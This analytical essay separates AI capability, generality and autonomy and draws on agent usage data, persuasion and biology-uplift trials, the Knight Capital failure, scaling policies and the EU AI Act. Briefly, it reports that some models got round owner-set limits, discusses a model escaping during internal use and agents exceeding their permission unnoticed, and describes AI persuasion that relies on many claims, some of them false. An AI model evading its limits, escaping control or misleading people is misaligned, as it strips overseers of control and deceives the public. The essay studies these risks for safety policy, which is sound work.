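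If agents complete slightly less than half of OpenAI's 2-to-4-hour tasks, their 50 per cent horizon on this work is probably no more than about three hours. That is much shorter than METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The comparison is not exact, because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's tasks come from its own researchers. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses this kind of data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how long a task AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. METR's explanation of its method supports part of this argument. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs depend on other people and on unwritten knowledge.

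Agents sometimes need human help to complete a task. In September 2026, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of 4 to 8 hours had needed human intervention. This is also OpenAI's own finding. If the same proportion held in November and the 35 per cent included every success, agents completed fewer than 18 in every 100 such tasks unaided.

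Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of work Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Claude leads this work under human supervision, and Anthropic classed none of the work as fully autonomous. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models to rate the work.

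The index can't show why the share rose. Claude may have become able to lead work that it couldn't before, or staff may have let it lead work that it could already do, and the index would look the same either way. The index is good evidence that capability and autonomy rose together at one company over six months, but weak evidence that one caused the other.

METR's separate investigation of Anthropic found rapid progress, with people still in charge of most of the work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to internal data and staff from August to October 2026. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. However, staff told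 METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions.

So models can be capable enough to speed up their own development considerably while still working mostly as assistants. METR also saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part, so the separation between capability and autonomy may not last. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the report before it came out. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

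In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two projects are too few to give a success rate, but they show that an agent can carry out a whole project without help and still produce research that experts won't accept, in which case its autonomy exceeds its capability.

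### How much autonomy people allow

Measures of unaided ability show what people could delegate to a system, but usage data is needed to show what they do delegate. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy in practice uses data from its coding agent, Claude Code, including a sample of 500,000 sessions. It also uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) made by agents that other companies had built on Claude. All the results are self-reported, and Claude did much of the classification.

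The median uninterrupted stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. If capability alone determined how long the agent worked, this figure should have jumped whenever Anthropic released a better model. Instead it rose smoothly, then fell somewhat after mid-January, although the models had not become less capable. Anthropic suggests that new users and a return from holiday projects to more tightly defined work may explain the fall.

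How long an agent runs is an imperfect measure of its autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in less time. Approval settings are more direct evidence of how much autonomy users allow. Claude Code users must approve each action by default, but they can turn on automatic approval for all actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 did it in more than 40 per cent.

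New and experienced users had access to the same models, so differences in capability can't easily explain this gap. Experience probably explains it, though people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its stretches of work compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They gave it more permission in advance and then stepped in when something went wrong.

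Anthropic staff's use of Claude Code is the clearest case of ability and autonomy rising together. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models would explain both changes, but so would staff learning to give clearer instructions, and the study doesn't separate the two.

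Human involvement fell with task complexity in one part of the data and rose in another. Among agents built by other companies, people were involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. In Claude Code, however, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Letting an agent ask questions can therefore bring people back in on the very tasks where approving every step would be too slow.

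Claude also scored the autonomy of tool calls from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Checking whether computer systems were running normally scored 8.0 and sending meeting reminders scored 7.6, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2. High autonomy was common in routine work that needs little capability, as with the file-deleting script. Such scores are better for comparing actions than for measuring autonomy in absolute terms.

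A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of tool calls, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The first figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But Anthropic could also have missed later human checks outside the data it could see.

The sample counts actions, not agents, so agents that act more often get more weight. If one coding agent makes 900 tool calls and ten reminder agents make 10 each, the coding agent accounts for 90 per cent of the calls but is only one of the 11 agents. Software engineering made up nearly half the calls, so the averages reflect coding more than other kinds of work.

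The AI Agent Index covers more companies but measures less directly. Staufer and colleagues used public sources to record 45 items for each of its 30 agents as of the end of 2025, including the agent's place on Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy level |
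|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agent | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business agent, while a user sets it up | 13 | 1 to 2 |
| Business agent, once in use | The same 13 | 3 to 5 |

These levels vary far more than the underlying models do. Almost all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, but a business agent may rise from Level 1 to Level 5 when its owner switches it on. One product can also cover several levels. Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat at Level 1 and "deep research" in the same kind of product at Levels 3 to 5.

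The AI Agent Index reports that autonomy levels have been rising as companies release more agents. Of the 13 agents it lists with the highest levels of autonomy, only four have a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. For the other nine, the public has the developer's description of how independently the agent works but little evidence of how it behaves.

The index can't show how closely capability and autonomy go together across all AI systems, because it leaves out systems with low autonomy. A very capable model that only answers questions would not qualify, however many people used it, and neither would an agent that does only one job. As a result, the systems in the index are more alike than AI systems in general, and many of the cases that would count against a single scale for capability, generality and autonomy are missing.

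Two of its entries, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and HubSpot's Breeze, run only on OpenAI's models. ChatGPT Agent works at Levels 2 to 4 and asks its user to approve sensitive steps such as paying for an order. Breeze is a tool for building business agents, which can work at Level 5, starting whenever a customer's data changes and finishing without approval. The two products may use different versions of OpenAI's models, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. But HubSpot's agents mostly work inside a company's own databases, while ChatGPT Agent can act on websites across the internet, so greater capability is unlikely to explain why HubSpot's agents have more autonomy.

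## How the conflation distorts judgements of risk

People who treat capability, generality and autonomy as one property can misjudge risk in four ways. They may infer autonomy from capability, take low autonomy as a sign of safety, take a narrow task as a sign of safety, or set a safety threshold on one property when the danger comes from another. For example, HubSpot's agents and ChatGPT Agent both run on OpenAI's models, but they need different safeguards because they differ in autonomy. An assessor who rated only the models would miss this difference, so an assessment has to cover each product's autonomy as well as what its model can do for a user who wants to cause harm.

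### Inferring autonomy from capability

Assuming that autonomy automatically comes with capability makes loss of control look like an inevitable result of progress, and obscures the role of the people who decided how to deploy a system.

Suppose a bank uses a model to correct customers' account details, and staff check most of the corrections. The bank then buys a model that makes half as many mistakes, so the bank lets far more of its corrections go through unchecked.

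unchecked errors = unchecked corrections × error rate

| | Unchecked corrections a week | Error rate | Unchecked errors a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| New model, same checks | 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| New model, fewer checks | 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 50 |

Errors rose fiftyfold after the bank installed a more capable model because the managers also dropped the checks, a decision they could reverse the same afternoon. The new model alone would have halved the errors.

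The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) is a public commitment to add safeguards as the company's models improve. One passage lists autonomy as a source of catastrophic risk because AI systems may become capable of more autonomy as they "continue to scale", and so be able to proliferate. Scaling here means making systems more capable. The passage doesn't mention the decision to give a model internet access or to leave it running unsupervised. The policy is more careful elsewhere, where it notes that its tests of autonomy cover what a model could do if nobody intervened to stop it, and that this condition "limits the risk significantly".

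The omission matters most after an accident. Feng and colleagues cite the concern that autonomous AI makes it harder to trace who is accountable for what a system does. An investigator who attributes an accident to the model's growing abilities may never ask who chose the default settings or who switched off the approvals. Morris and colleagues' autonomy table partly avoids this problem because it pairs example risks with roles that designers and users choose.

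The best reply is that owners may not have much choice. Competition may push them to remove approvals, and a capable model may get round the limits they set, as some of OpenAI's models did in 2026. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for the extreme case of a model escaping while the company was still using it internally. The escape could not then be blamed on a decision to release the model.

Even in that case, people decided to train the model and how much access to give it when running it. The 2023 policy reflected this by committing Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. For a weak model, the most important decision is probably how to deploy it, but for a very capable one it may be whether to train it at all.

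### Taking low autonomy for safety

A chat model that only replies to messages can't delete a company's files, but it can influence the person reading its replies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this influence in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people.

In most of the experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy. They then chatted, usually for about 15 minutes, with an AI system or a person who argued for that position, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

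| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost by about 4 points.

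In another experiment, participants chatted with an AI system or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of the claims were false, participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

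The AI needed very little autonomy to do this. The researchers chose its position, strategy and audience, and all it could do was send text. Nobody approved the individual messages, but approval would make little difference in a real campaign, because the campaigner would be the one approving them. Human approval prevents actions the approver doesn't want, so it doesn't protect third parties whom the approver intends to mislead.

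Who controls a persuasive model therefore matters more than how independently it works. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such models could strengthen already powerful organisations, or the AI companies, which decide what positions their models will argue for. Cheap access could also help small charities compete with larger ones.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, they found that the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation. The participants were also paid volunteers, and few people would spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot without pay. More autonomy might overcome some of these limits. A system that could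 find its own audience, start conversations and return every few months would probably have more influence than one that people have to seek out.

Biology is a mixed case. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to learn techniques that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had internet access, and the other half also had leading language models from mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Neither group received training in laboratory techniques.

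Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce this difference, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of those without models and 40 per cent of those with them to finish. With so few finishing, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

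Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added an analysis that combined all the tasks. It estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

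The models helped much more with work done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that non-experts with language models could match or exceed experts on tasks relevant to biological security. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn sterile technique by watching someone than by reading instructions. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences, which a beginner would have trouble noticing.

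How much protection low autonomy gives therefore depends on what is left for the person to do. In a typed conversation, very little is left, because the text itself does the persuading. In a laboratory, the person still has to handle the cells and the equipment, and in 2025 nearly all the beginners failed at this, with or without AI. That result supports inferring safety from low autonomy, but it applies to beginners using models that are now more than a year old. It isn't good evidence about trained biologists, who could spot a model's mistakes and already have the manual skills.

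### Taking narrowness for safety

Narrow systems can also do a great deal of damage. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost control of a program whose only job was to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million. The program followed fixed rules and involved no AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong.

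The program contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter stopped this function from sending more orders once it had bought or sold all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check that the old function still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server therefore started running the old function, which the counter no longer stopped.

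In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning them.

Knight had warnings of the fault but no automatic way to act on them. Its computers sent staff 97 e-mails before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed such messages as alerts. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. At the average rate, the positions passed $2 million in about a second, so an automatic stop at that limit could have prevented nearly all the loss. Instead, staff tried to fix the program while it was running by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers fail in the same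 way.

Knight's program would be near the bottom of a scale of capability or generality. The danger came from letting it trade without approval, at high speed and with direct access to the market. A more capable program might have been safer. Another part of Knight's software had already recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the program sending the trades.

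The SEC attributed the loss to inadequate controls at the firm. It said that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident, and that Knight had no procedure for shutting the program down when it behaved strangely. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The rule Knight broke requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset financial limits, regardless of how sophisticated the software sending them is.

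The best argument for inferring safety from narrowness is that a narrow system can only fail in a narrow way. Anthropic's 2023 policy gives a system trained only to play chess as an example of AI that obviously poses no risk of catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Knight's loss was far smaller, at less than $500 million. The program also couldn't copy itself, deceive anyone or do anything except trade, so people could stop it once they understood the problem.

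This is a good reason to worry less about permanently losing control of narrow systems. But a chess program is safe partly because it isn't connected to anything important. An equally narrow program that opened the gates of a dam could kill many people in one night. Narrowness limits the kinds of harm a system can do, but the amount depends more on what the system is connected to, how fast it acts and whether anything stops it automatically.

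### Setting a threshold on the wrong property

AI companies publish frameworks that require extra safeguards once a model reaches certain thresholds. Feng and colleagues point out that several of these thresholds, including some of Anthropic's and DeepMind's, depend on whether a model can complete a task autonomously. They compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that can do so only if its user gives a single approval. A framework that tests only whether an agent can earn money alone would treat the first agent as more dangerous, although in practice the risks are similar.

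A fraudster who has to approve an AI agent's actions once a day is hardly less dangerous than one whose agent needs no approval, because the fraudster will always approve. Approval matters much more when the user is honest and the agent proposes something the user would reject. A threshold based on whether an agent needs approval could therefore work well for detecting agents that might escape human control, but badly for detecting agents that could help criminals.

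Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold of the kind that Feng and colleagues criticise. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter security and testing at each higher level. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed "low-level autonomous capabilities". Either condition was enough, and Anthropic emphasised this by putting the "or" in capital letters when it announced the policy.

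To check for autonomous capabilities, testers would give a model tasks that an expert could do in two to eight hours, such as building a simple program that spreads between badly protected computers. They would not answer its questions. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. This is a test of unaided ability, and a strict one. The chance of passing a task is:

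chance of passing = 1 − (1 − success rate)^10

A model that succeeds in only 10 per cent of its attempts therefore has a 65 per cent chance of passing any one task. Assuming the attempts are independent, it would have about a 77 per cent chance of passing at least three of the policy's five example tasks, which is enough to reach the threshold. Anthropic set the standard this low because it expected developers could easily make such a model more reliable.

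A similar argument supports testing models at full autonomy, even if the developer plans to require approval for every action. A customer can remove the approvals after release, and anyone who steals the model won't keep them. The 2023 policy also called for testing with the best available methods of drawing out a model's abilities, including further training and extra tools. On this view, the level of permission at launch is a poor basis for a threshold because it is easy to change.

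This reply is partly convincing, but a model working alone isn't always the worst case. Suppose an agent completes a cyberattack in 5 per cent of attempts by itself and in 60 per cent when a moderately skilled person helps at one difficult step. Criminals can supply that person, so a test without help would greatly underestimate the danger. A cautious tester would try the model both alone and with help, and judge the risk by the higher success rate. Anthropic's separate condition for misuse allowed for such help in principle, so the criticism applies mainly to frameworks that rely on the autonomy test alone.

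By 2026 Anthropic was naming its thresholds after a kind of harm or a use of AI, whereas its 2023 policy had named autonomy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage, and automated research and development. At the sabotage threshold, Anthropic commits to describing both its models' capabilities and how it monitors them. This makes sense because a model needs access as well as skill to sabotage anything important.

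The research threshold has changed the most. In 2025 Anthropic split it into two levels, the lower of which concerned the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. One test in the 2026 policy is whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that this means doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. The test should give the same result whether the models work alone or need an approval every hour, so the gap in Feng and colleagues' example mostly closes.

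But the new wording is harder to test. Testers can count how many of five tasks a model passes, but they can't run the same year of research twice, with and without AI. Even under the older wording, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the highest threshold for cyberattacks, called Critical, depends partly on whether a model can act without human help. A model with tools reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. A model that needed an expert's help at one step could fall short of both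 conditions and still be extremely useful to a hostile government.

OpenAI's next level down, High, covers much of this gap. It includes models that remove existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyberattacks on a large scale, whether or not a person is involved. The main difference in consequences is that a High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development. The condition about human intervention therefore makes more sense, because no outside customers can misuse the model during development, and much of the danger is what it might do by itself.

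### How the EU's AI Act treats the three properties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts by separating the three properties. Article 3(1) includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system, which is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The Act doesn't grade these levels, and greater autonomy doesn't by itself put a system in a stricter category. An introductory note describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without it, which combines the independence a system actually has with its ability to work unaided.

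The same note excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Knight's program and the file-deleting script would probably fall outside the Act, however long they ran unsupervised. This is reasonable for a law about AI, but other rules, such as the one Knight broke, then have to cover simple software that acts without supervision.

Article 3(63) covers generality, defining a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Any measure of breadth needs a standard for how well each task must be done, and here that standard is competence. Article 3(64) covers capability, defining "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as the leading models improve.

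Article 51 uses high-impact capabilities to decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". Developers of such models have extra duties, including testing for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. This figure is a rough guide to capability and generality, but it does not indicate how much autonomy a model is permitted.

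The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk using the criteria in Annex XIII. One of these criteria, on tests of a model's capabilities, covers the number of tasks the model can do without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, its "level of autonomy" and the tools it can use. The Act thus partly merges the properties again, by putting generality, autonomy and agency under capability. The Annex doesn't state how much each should count, or whether a high level of one can make up for a low level of another.

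The merging does less harm here than on a ladder of levels, because the Commission only has to decide yes or no and can consider each factor separately. The larger problem is that a model has no permissions until someone builds it into a product, so its "level of autonomy" can only sensibly mean what it could do unaided. If a company later lets an agent built on the model act without approval, the risk rises but the model's classification stays the same.

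For finished products, the EU AI Act treats autonomy separately. Under Article 14, human oversight of a high-risk system must suit its risks, its level of autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The Act identifies most high-risk systems by their purpose, so a chatbot intended to influence how people vote counts as high-risk even if it can only talk and therefore has little autonomy.

The Act is more open to criticism on narrowness. Under Article 6(3), a system used in a high-risk area such as recruitment can avoid the high-risk category if it performs only a "narrow procedural task", unless it builds profiles of people. The Act's notes give the example of detecting duplicates among many applications. Most such tools are probably harmless, but one that ran unchecked and treated applicants with the same name as duplicates could remove thousands of people from consideration before anyone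 noticed.

### Safeguards for each combination

A regulator or company can avoid many of these errors by assessing capability and autonomy separately before choosing a safeguard. The simplified table below leaves out generality, which affects how many kinds of harm are possible, and access to money, machinery or networks, which affects how serious the harm can be. An owner can move a system from low to high autonomy in minutes by switching off an approval step, so a product that offers this option needs the safeguards for both levels.

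| Capability | Autonomy | Example | Main risk | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Basic spelling checker | A user accepts a wrong correction | Ordinary testing and clear information about its limits |
| Low | High | Knight's trading program | One mistake repeats thousands of times before anyone stops it | Automatic shutdown and firm limits on spending |
| High | Low | Persuasive chat model | Someone uses it to mislead or harm other people | Controls on who can use it and for what, with checks on accuracy |
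| High | High | Research agent that works for days with internet access | It goes beyond its permission in ways its owner doesn't notice or can't stop | Enforced limits on access, and independent monitoring that can halt its work |
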